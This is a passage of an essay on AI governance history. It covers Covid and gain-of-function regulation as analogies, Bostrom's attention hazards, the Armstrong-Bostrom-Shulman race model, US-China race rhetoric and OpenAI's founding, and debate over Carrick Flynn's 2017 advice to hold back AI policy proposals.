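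In the discussion that followed, one LessWrong member wrote that the FDA would not be regulating AI, but that some other agency probably would, and it might share the FDA's habit of using its one tool to justify its jobs. The member soon conceded that this was not very fair to the FDA. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, said that the people he knew of in AI governance did not fit the description. He distrusted any theory in which a small group working full time on a problem is hugely irrational by its own standards.

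Shah also doubted that the pandemic was a good model. Most institutions took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if there were several years' warning about AI. People can also decide not to deploy a dangerous AI system, but they have no such control over which viruses evolve. Another reader thought that a disease which went from obscurity to worldwide disruption within weeks was closer to a fast takeoff. These are good objections to using Covid as a model for AI, though Krakovna's example of the protective equipment is still valid, because experts had predicted such an outbreak for years and the precaution was cheap.

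Her post also came too early to include the best evidence on the other side. In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid for vaccines to go into production before anyone knew whether they worked. The first authorisation came within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Three weeks of FDA review did harm when thousands were dying each week, but it was far quicker than the agency's handling of Omegaven. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later LessWrong post, makes the general point that people had drawn these lessons in the middle of the crisis. In a follow-up comment on the original post, the writer, apparently Krakovna herself, took some hope from governments' generally faster response to the Omicron variant.

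Operation Warp Speed also gives some support to the idea that racing to develop a technology takes a government less skill than regulating it, which would not reassure people worried about an AI race.

### Gain-of-function research as a test case

Gain-of-function research alters an organism so that it can do something new. The controversial experiments make a virus deadlier or better at spreading, so that scientists can prepare for natural strains that might change in the same way. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic. Nobody has established whether Covid came from a laboratory, but many in the AI safety community thought the possibility alone should have led to a ban on such experiments.

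Nate Soares of MIRI applied this to AI in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. He considered the biological problem far easier, since many of these laboratories depend on public money and, in his view, only about half a dozen researchers really wanted to do the work. AI has enormous commercial forces behind it, and the case for expecting disaster is more abstract. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet despite "valiant effort", Soares wrote, "we've been able to do approximately nothing". He saw little reason to expect governments to act on AI if they could not act on an easier problem after such a warning.

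John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, similarly challenged people who hoped that a demonstration of frightening AI would move governments to act. He asked how such a demonstration could get governments to cooperate on preventing dangerous AI when the world had not banned gain-of-function research.

Soares's critics disputed how much one case could prove. One replied that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, so there might still be a 10 per cent chance of sane behaviour on AI. A reader of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* argued on the EA Forum that the response to a warning depends partly on how suddenly the harm arrives and whether it makes a good political story.

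Others questioned whether anyone had seriously pushed for a ban on gain-of-function research. According to one commenter, far more effective altruists were interested in AI policy than in biological risk, and few of the latter were working on the gain-of-function issue. In *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a LessWrong member vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity people had not made a ban their priority because they saw easier ways to make progress. If so, the lack of a ban is weaker evidence of what governments would do under serious pressure.

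*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues more specifically that American laboratories escaped restrictions because Covid did not come from them. It predicts that if journalists could blame millions of deaths on a large technology company, the public would demand a crackdown, and politicians would impose heavy burdens on anyone building something similar.

The history of other bans gave some support to each side. One commenter remembered Anders Sandberg of FHI concluding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", with chemical weapons, ozone-damaging chemicals and human cloning as examples. By that rule, AI would be very hard to ban. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because many states had reason to want them and few acquired them. But both superpowers wanted to stop their spread and had enough leverage over smaller countries to do it.

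Soares also left an earlier American restriction out of his argument. In 2014 the government paused federal funding for selected experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021). It lifted the pause in 2017 and required risk-benefit assessments instead. So officials had acted on this danger years before Covid, without a disaster to prompt them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated the lessons of Covid with Yudkowsky, said that opponents of the research had managed to ban it but "the ban just didn't stick".

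Federal policy on gain-of-function research has since changed again. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a May 2024 framework meant to balance benefits and risks was still in its early stages when Donald Trump won a second term. In 2025 he ordered research agencies to pause or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function work. A government-wide policy dated 20 July 2026 now bars federal money for such research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes outside review for borderline projects and penalties that include up to five years without funding.

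*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against risky virology, welcomes the prohibition and its coverage of borderline cases. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying the new rules could prove too lax or too strict. All 40 projects that agencies paused in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

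Soares was broadly right about the situation when he wrote, but the American government did eventually act, more than five years after the pandemic began and without a proven laboratory leak or a global agreement. The government used its control of research grants, and the administration says it needs new legislation to deal with privately funded work. The comparison with AI is still discouraging in that respect, because private companies pay for most advanced AI and withholding grants would hardly slow it.

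### Noticing, stopping and steering

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, recently argued in *We can prevent progress* against people who say that nobody can hold back AI. The FDA can keep a useful drug off the market for years, she reasoned, so governments can slow down a technology that companies want to sell. Her starkest example is the FDA's ban on human trials of vaccines for strep A, a bacterial infection, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also cited nuclear power and human cloning, in a list she had used in her December 2022 AI Impacts essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that technology responds to funding, costs and rules, and that a long delay would generally be enough even if governments could not halt AI completely.

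Her argument shows that people had been using "competence" to mean several different abilities. A government has to notice a danger and be able to stop or slow the activity that causes it. To do this well, it also has to block only what is harmful and let the rest continue. The early response to Covid is evidence that governments can be slow to notice a danger. Omegaven and the suspended tuberculosis projects are evidence that a government was quite capable of stopping things but chose badly what to stop. Soares doubted that governments could stop dangerous research, but the FDA's critics had unintentionally collected some of the best evidence that they could.

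Some AI policies would need more of these abilities than others. An agency that licenses AI systems one by one has to judge which are dangerous, so it could easily repeat the FDA's mistakes. A limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a system requires less judgement about each case. The FDA's record is therefore a stronger objection to licensing than to a crude limit. Some people even drew the opposite conclusion from that record. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* holds up the agency's development as a model for overseeing AI.

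Crude restrictions also have problems. One of Grace's readers was confident that the American government could overwhelm AI developers with paperwork, but expected this to slow safety research at least as much. Omegaven gives this worry some support, since the cost of approval was most discouraging for a cheap treatment that nobody expected to make much money.

Another reader thought AI combined three obstacles that none of Grace's examples had all at once: experts disagree about the danger, the economic cost of stopping would be huge, and countries would have to coordinate quickly. Someone replied that advocates can build agreement among experts, so their disagreement is no reason to give up. That is a fair answer to the first obstacle, but it doesn't address the other two.

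A law would also have to define what it forbids. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, a sceptic asked how an approval office would find staff who could tell AGI code from any other program. His opponent thought the job would be easier than regulating finance. He argued that if an AGI project cost more than a billion dollars, fewer than 20 Western firms might be able to attempt one, and they would have good reason to report each other for cheating. The sceptic agreed that a limit on computing power was more likely to work than a rule based on concepts. His opponent admitted that everything depended on the cost, and that policy would probably achieve little if as many people could build AGI as can run a hedge fund.

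## The fear of starting a race between states

Critics of the FDA expected governments to obstruct AI clumsily, but others in the safety community feared that a government that understood AI would want it and be quite good at acquiring it.

Anyone who argues that AI could kill everybody also implies that it could be very powerful, presumably enough to outwit any army. An official responsible for national security may conclude that his own country should have such a system. People who give this warning also say that nobody knows how to control it, but the official can discount that part more easily, since he may see control as a problem his country's engineers can solve.

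Defence and intelligence agencies would then have a strong case for taking charge of the subject, because they have the money and a duty to prevent surprises. They would classify the research, so outsiders could no longer check it and scientists in rival countries could no longer share safety methods. Each side would notice that the other had stopped publishing, assume the worst and hurry. Safety testing would be an obvious thing to cut because it takes time.

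In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar case about haste and secrecy, arguing that racing would hinder cooperation between the US and China on safety research, and that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

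Any of these steps could fail. Officials might ignore the warning, or believe all of it and become cautious. The armed forces might also work with AI companies without taking them over, which is closer to what has happened so far. Chatham House (2026) describes commercial AI firms becoming part of national security and defence systems, and warns of a powerful "tech-military complex".

### Attention hazards

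Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogued ways that true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all a capable developer needs. An attention hazard can arise even when the data and the idea are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and experts who publicly worry about one shorten the search. If a country's defenders talk mainly about viruses, its enemies may infer that viruses are more promising weapons than chemicals.

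On this reasoning, the fact that I. J. Good had published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965 did not justify briefing governments on it. A defence minister had probably never read Good and might first learn of the idea from a briefing.

Bostrom was describing a type of harm, though, and he said he would not try to estimate how common or serious such harms were. He acknowledged that studying existential risk might do more harm than good, but added that one likes to believe the opposite. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy will guess that the idea is valuable. He later published *Superintelligence* for general readers, so he evidently did not think the hazard ruled out publicity. The hazard should also shrink as a subject becomes famous, since one more warning adds little risk once companies are advertising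 the technology.

The same paper includes an argument for restraint that an adviser could have taken to the American government. Knowledge of new weapons leaks, and secrecy can perhaps keep a country no more than about one generation ahead of its enemies. If a country is already far ahead in conventional arms and rushes to invent the fission bomb, it may only cause its enemies to get one sooner. Bostrom concluded that a leading country that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible may do best to advance as slowly as it safely can.

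### "Racing to the Precipice"

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple mathematical model of the danger, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

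µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, the most capable team usually wins, and teams gain little by taking risks. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with no enmity does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

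Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that value is 1 or more.

Suppose there are two teams, with µ and *e* both equal to 1. The formula gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team now cuts its safety from 0.50 to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth about 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The two effects cancel out, and it has no reason to cut further. At any higher level of safety, the gain would exceed the loss, and both teams would keep cutting.

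With µ still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make these outcomes worse. Knowing how far along each team is also makes them worse, which surprised the three researchers. A leader who can see a rival close behind will take more risks to stay in front, while teams without this knowledge have less reason to take them.

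The race claim fits into this model. Two companies with moderate enmity and no knowledge of their own capabilities would run no risk of disaster. If a warning turned their contest into one between hostile states, *e* would double and the risk would rise to one half. The risk would rise further if other states joined.

But the model can't be used to predict whether a government would respond to a warning by joining the race or by regulating it, which is what someone deciding whether to give the warning most needs to know. In the model, every team is already racing and knows exactly how its precautions affect the risk, so a warning would inform no one. There is also no regulator who could punish a team for choosing a low *s*.

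The paper's remedies are largely political. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations, merging projects and agreeing to take more precautions than teams would take at equilibrium. In the first example, an agreement on complete safety would double each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. Governments cannot make such an agreement if nobody discusses the problem with them.

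### Race rhetoric and imaginary rivals

Describing AI development as a race can be dangerous even if no one is racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up their argument and added that talk of a race makes ethical considerations look like obstacles for developers to remove.

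The attention hazard is a reason to say less about AI, but someone worried about race rhetoric can still brief officials on how AI systems fail, as long as the briefing does not rank countries.

*Are you really in a race?* (2022), by the existential risk researcher Haydn Belfield, retold two historical episodes in which brilliant people raced against a rival who was not racing. In one of them, the physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. By August 1939 he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first, and he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging him to act. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, cost 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP in its peak year. Germany had decided against a similar effort in June 1942, partly because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years and come too late for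 the war. The only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project was Joseph Rotblat, who left after learning in 1944 that there was no German programme to deter.

Daniel Ellsberg's story began in the late 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield guessed that the build-up of these missiles would have come around five years later without the false alarm, and that nuclear weapons would have come perhaps a decade later without the scientists' campaign for the Manhattan Project.

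Belfield feared that AI safety researchers would one day convince themselves of an "AGI gap" and campaign for a crash programme to close it. He found Ellsberg's account of RAND uncomfortably familiar, especially the round-the-clock work and the sense of secret insight. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their twenties, had not joined the generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield advised researchers to check that a rival really was racing and to be suspicious of demands for secrecy. He also reminded them that governments cannot run such projects without scientists.

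Some readers thought Belfield was judging with hindsight. One argued that, given what people knew in 1939, it was right to race a murderous regime that might have been building a bomb. Belfield agreed that the decision was defensible at the time, but found it striking that the build-ups continued after the truth came out. Another reader objected that both his main cases were about overestimating a rival, although the United States had also underestimated one when it expected the Soviets to need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out which mistake was more common.

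Belfield's two cases are not examples of the attention hazard that worried the safety community, because Szilárd and RAND's analysts asked for weapons rather than restraint. They helped persuade officials that an enemy might get ahead. A reader described a closer precedent in the comments, writing that Japan had supposedly begun its biological weapons programme because Western writers were warning about germ warfare and calling for a ban. By this account, the Japanese assumed that the West already had such weapons. If that is right, campaigners for a ban helped cause what they feared, but a hedged claim in a comment thread is weak evidence.

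Belfield's advice to find out about rivals is compatible with the mathematical model, even though knowledge makes a race more dangerous in that model. Discovering that a rival is just behind you is dangerous, but Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that every team competes, which ruled out the great relief of discovering that there is no rival.

### What drew governments to AI

Governments took a strategic interest in AI well before the safety community began to lobby them. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whichever nation led in AI would rule the world, and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, counted more than a dozen governments with national AI initiatives. The Pentagon had started earlier. According to CNAS's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), AI was crucial to the "Third Offset", its plan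 to keep its military lead through technology, and Project Maven was already using algorithms in the fight against ISIS.

Safety researchers had occasionally spoken out before 2017. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in 2015, and the open letter on autonomous weapons that year said an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pressed ahead. Nobody has produced evidence that either influenced the Russian or Chinese government, and both governments had obvious commercial and military reasons to want AI. The letter's arms race vocabulary was also useful to people who wanted more investment in AI. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, who was asking the United States to invest more when he remarked in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it".

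Companies did far more to promote the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's AI plan alarmed technology and defence circles. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, used the Chinese threat to argue for a bigger Pentagon AI budget and won large contracts. Opponents of safety laws later used the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

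Much of what the safety community had feared happened. Politicians came to see AI as a contest and caution as a handicap. The community's silence about legislation did not prevent this, because people with AI products to sell could persuade politicians by pointing to a foreign rival, without any warning from philosophers.

The evidence against the safety community is stronger for the years after 2020. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in Washington's policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Safety researchers had been discussing all three for years, and Bostrom had coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for the kind of lead the third describes. According to Transformer, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, both of which Open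 Philanthropy funded, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking. The administration's limits on chip exports to China came partly from these ideas.

People from the safety world also made the case in public. Dario Amodei, who had reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 and now ran Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a group of democracies build AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote the same year that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then launched an investment fund that bought into energy companies, chips and data centres. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang. The paper advised states on how to stay militarily competitive, but also urged all nations to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors.

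These people did tell governments that AI was a prize, much as people who feared a race had predicted, but they did so deliberately. The original fear was that an official would misread a plea for caution, whereas Aschenbrenner intended the conclusion his readers drew.

China may also have been a partly imaginary rival. Its main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. Its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would need. This resembles the situation Belfield warned about, though published plans would not reveal a secret programme. The article also calls for some caution, because it draws on a forthcoming paper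 by its author, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and so is not independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier work on race rhetoric. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, under its new name.

### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI is the clearest case of alarm about AI leading to a new competitor. It began in California in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that *Superintelligence* partly motivated its founding, and concludes that the fear of sparking a race "wasn't paranoid". In a May 2015 email that came out in Musk's later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

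Altman had understood the warning and decided to compete. In the mathematical model's terms, he added a team to the race, and others followed. According to Transformer, some OpenAI researchers became alarmed at how fast the company was moving and left to found Anthropic, adding another team.

In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

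OpenAI's history is evidence for the attention hazard, but it does little to justify avoiding politicians in particular. Altman picked up the alarm about AI from a bestselling book, which a rule against lobbying would not have kept from him. Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, was also a real competitor, so other companies would probably have raced without OpenAI, though perhaps later. The safety community was careful around officials but stayed close to the people most able to act on the idea that AI was powerful.

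### A Manhattan Project and a dialogue

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else. It is hard to say how much safety advocates had to do with this. Aschenbrenner's essay had appeared that June, so the idea was already circulating. But defence hawks had their own reasons to want such a programme. The panel exists to examine the threat from China, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

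Two months later, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argued against racing from the hawks' own assumptions. If superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The advantage would also be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. The paper concluded that states face a problem of trust, in which both would prefer mutual restraint if each could rely on the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) added that when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race.

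These arguments depend on officials taking the danger seriously. A government that has heard only that AI is powerful will see it as a prize, and will have no selfish reason to hold back until it also hears about loss of control. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) makes a similar point, arguing that AI is not clearly an arms race because going fast may not be good even for the winner. If this is right, the most dangerous warning is one that conveys AI's power but not the risk of losing control of it, and the early community's reluctance to explain itself to governments left others to tell them about the power.

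The American and Chinese governments have also discussed the risks with each other. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for talks on AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of early October, the next meeting was due by November.

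Safety advocates had publicly asked for something like this. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and Sanders later appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, responded to such calls by writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within about a week, as Transformer noted, the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks, with Bessent leading the American side. The timing does not show that Sanders or MIRI changed anyone's mind, but open talk of superintelligence did not stop the two governments from agreeing to discuss it. Both were still competing hard and had so far committed to little more than talking.

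## Carrick Flynn's 2017 advice to hold back policy proposals

In September 2017, Carrick Flynn advised effective altruists that it was too early to propose most AI policies. Much of his careers post, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, urged people to join the field, but he also explained why most of them would have to wait before they could do anything useful in it.

Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, had joined FHI about two years before the post on a three-week contract as office manager. By the time he wrote it, he had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme. He stressed that the post expressed only his personal views, but anyone who wanted a job in such a small field had good reason to listen to him.

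### Why policy work was "mostly stalled"

Flynn distinguished between AI strategy research and AI policy implementation. Strategy research is the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI. Implementation covers the lobbying, communications and political work of putting the findings into effect. He thought that implementation depended on strategy research, and that strategy research was stuck.

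AI strategy research was stuck because its main questions were too confused to answer. Strategists wanted to know, for example, whether one group or several would control the most powerful AI, how open AI research should be, and how to prevent an arms race, but they had no agreed concepts or methods for studying these questions. Before others could investigate them, somebody had to do what Flynn called disentanglement research, which turns a muddled question into clearer ones.

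Ben Garfinkel, who read a draft, gave an example of a question that needed this treatment: how might AI plausibly develop, and how do the policy implications of each path differ? He thought the most likely path lay between steady improvement and a sudden jump. He wanted a good classification of these scenarios so that people could say, for example, that a policy would help in two of them but not in a third. He wrote that AI strategy was "not there yet".

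Flynn thought very few people could do this work. He had tried it himself and failed. He could recognise that Bostrom did it well but had no idea how. His best advice to beginners was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". The only sign of talent he trusted was a record of having done such research, which made it hard to recruit anyone new.

Until those few people made progress, he argued, policy implementation was "mostly stalled", and a large majority of the people who wanted to help could not contribute directly. He advised them to study, build their careers and try to reach positions of influence, especially in the American federal government, while staying in close touch with other effective altruists. Once the direction was clear, there might be only a very narrow window for a "massive, sophisticated mobilization", so they had to be ready to act at short notice.

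So Flynn expected the community to enter politics eventually, and on a large scale. His objection was almost entirely that policy proposals were premature, whereas Yudkowsky doubted whether legislation could work at all.

Flynn's advice was weak because he gave no test for when the waiting should end. He said that good disentanglement research is easy to recognise once it is done, but not how much would justify a bill. Young fields keep finding new confusions, so this one could go on waiting indefinitely. He also expected people to mobilise at short notice for work they would have spent years avoiding. Someone can learn how a committee operates from a job in government, but people mostly learn to lobby and campaign by doing it.

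### The consensus and the argument from path dependence

Flynn reported a "wide consensus in the community" that, apart from a few safe recommendations, it was important not to propose concrete policies prematurely. He cited no survey, but his acknowledgements show that he had consulted many of the influential people in the field, including Allan Dafoe, Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, who all worked on AI governance, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser later made a similar case in terms of "strategic clarity".

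Flynn warned that these readers did not necessarily endorse the post, and his endnotes record that some questioned whether disentanglement was as central as he claimed. They differed over how many well-defined questions were already available and how much answering them would help the field. This matters for his conclusion because, if many such questions remained, the field could have made progress on policy without waiting for another researcher like Bostrom.

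Flynn advised against simply trying something because of path dependence, meaning that early choices limit later ones. He did not know whether the community wanted tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning, a national AI laboratory, or strict liability for AI accidents (which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful). He pointed out that it is difficult to pass the exact opposite of a law you recently lobbied for, and that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

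The arms race is the stronger of the two examples, because stopping one requires each side to trust the other, while a government can usually reverse its own policy if it wants to. American policy on gain-of-function research has changed direction several times since 2014, although those changes concerned federal funding, which is easier to alter than a statute. Flynn's own examples also differ in how easy they would be to undo. A government could correct a mistake about research funding in a later budget, but a national laboratory would soon have thousands of employees and political support, which would make it hard to close. Path dependence is a good reason to start with proposals that are easy to undo, but Flynn used it to argue for waiting on nearly all proposals.

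### What Flynn would have told governments

Flynn did have a few recommendations that he considered robust, meaning good whatever the right strategy turned out to be. He thought governments should fund safety research, commit to a common good principle (roughly, that advanced AI should benefit everyone) and avoid arms races. He tentatively added that they should fund joint research projects in fairly neutral countries, with membership open to all.

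One reader thought even this short list might be controversial. Brundage was concerned about the fourth item because big new projects might leak information and make AI too political. He suggested that governments could instead give money and computing hardware to existing developers that let inspectors in. He wrote that "we 'know' arms races are probably bad" but not how best to prevent them.

"Avoid an arms race" is therefore a goal, and an official who agreed with it would still have had no specific action to take. Legislators could have acted on "Fund safety research", because they vote on research budgets every year. By Flynn's reasoning, effective altruists could have lobbied for that money in 2017 and would have gained practice and contacts for the mobilisation he expected later.

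In another endnote he listed ideas that he found very counterintuitive, though thoughtful people had given him at least minimally plausible arguments for them. According to these ideas, government regulation, openness, antitrust law, opposition to autonomous weapons, and drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad, while invasive surveillance, greater corporate concentration and weaker cybersecurity might be good. He called the arguments "tentative, weak, but colourable", and said that nobody held these positions strongly.

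Flynn did not explain the arguments, but the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors suggests one. In that model, disaster is less likely when fewer teams are racing, so breaking up a dominant AI company could be a mistake. The list shows why Flynn distrusted ordinary political instincts, but not that they were wrong, since a clever person can make a weak argument against almost any policy, including waiting. Deciding whether to act would require knowing how likely these odd possibilities were, which Flynn did not estimate.

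### Objections from people who read it

A forum user called klevanoff wrote the most thorough criticism. The user praised the post and agreed with most of it, but disputed the consensus against acting early. Klevanoff argued that many questions in AI strategy might never have a confident answer, so at some point more research would no longer be worthwhile. Klevanoff also argued that waiting does direct harm, citing the people who died before cities adopted sanitary standards.

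klevanoff then turned path dependence against Flynn. If early choices are hard to reverse, it matters a great deal who makes them, and people who cared less about rigour or human welfare were not going to wait. Those who give advice early also tend to have more influence later. Claiming an inside view of Washington, klevanoff reported that policymakers there had paid little attention to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but had definitely noticed Putin's comments. American think tanks were already hiring AI specialists. If AI strategists did nothing, governments would still make policy, but it would be "less considered policy".

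The same comment listed some advantages of starting early. People tend to stick with the first account they hear, so policymakers should probably learn about AI as a safety problem before somebody presents it as a source of military advantage. Both supporters and critics of a published proposal will also find its flaws for free. Finally, a movement can learn from reversible mistakes made early instead of making the same mistakes later, when more is at stake. klevanoff admitted that it is hard to know in advance which mistakes are reversible, and called for research on that question rather than immediate action.

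The point about first impressions has held up, since safety advocates who came to Washington later had to argue with people who already saw AI as a race against China. But an earlier effort might also have failed, because a handful of researchers from Oxford might have had little influence compared with firms that had products to sell.

Replying to klevanoff, WillPearson suggested a way to enter politics before solving AI strategy. Politicians in 2017 were worried about existing "narrow" AI and the jobs it might destroy, and they thought general AI was more than twenty years away. People concerned about general AI could work on the nearer problem, make clear that it was only "the first battle in a war", and build reputations that would be useful later. This is close to Flynn's career advice, except that people following WillPearson's suggestion would make policy in the meantime.

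Lee Sharkey thought disentanglement research was a valid idea, but that the concept itself needed disentangling because so much depended on it and people were so unsure how to identify the skill. Another reader searched the websites of MIRI and FHI for the word "disentanglement" and found nothing, since Flynn had made the term up for the post. The reader asked for three examples and a list of open questions, which newcomers would need to tell whether to attempt the work.

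When somebody asked which existing discipline came closest, Flynn named "really well done analytic philosophy", with Bostrom as his model. In the same reply (in *All of carrickflynn's Comments + Replies*), he also mentioned Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics. Schelling is an awkward example for someone who wants to postpone policy, because he developed many of his ideas while advising the American government during the Cold War, when it had to set nuclear policy before the theory was worked out.

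Sharkey also noticed a tension in Flynn's recommendations. If races are easier to start than to stop, early cooperation between governments is one of the few things that might prevent one. Sharkey therefore thought Flynn's fourth and most tentative idea deserved far more attention, but wanted more research on it first and did not call for lobbying.

Leung had suggested that a useful piece of disentanglement might divide a possible future into hypotheses that did not overlap and together covered every case. A commenter with experience of the medical establishment doubted that this method would reveal much about governments and companies. The commenter wrote that if ten smart effective altruists tried it on medicine, they would produce nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. The commenter argued that people understand complex organisations mainly by dealing with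 them, and advised effective altruists to work with or inside these institutions in the meantime, if necessary on less important problems.

This is probably the most damaging criticism of Flynn's sequence, because it puts practice before research. Flynn also wanted people in government, but mainly so that they would be in place when the strategists knew what to do. The commenter thought that what those people learned in government would be a large part of the strategy. The objection is weaker for questions that do not depend on how institutions behave, such as whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly, because working in government would teach people little about them.

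Another reader wondered whether the bottleneck would ever clear. Some opportunities to influence policy might last only one to five years, and foreseeing every drawback of a law seemed as hopeless as foreseeing every flaw in an AI system's design. Laws at least offer a better chance of correcting mistakes, though the reader conceded that this could still be very hard. The reader suggested that it might be better to start with small steps and learn from the results.

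### 80,000 Hours and the unilateralist's curse

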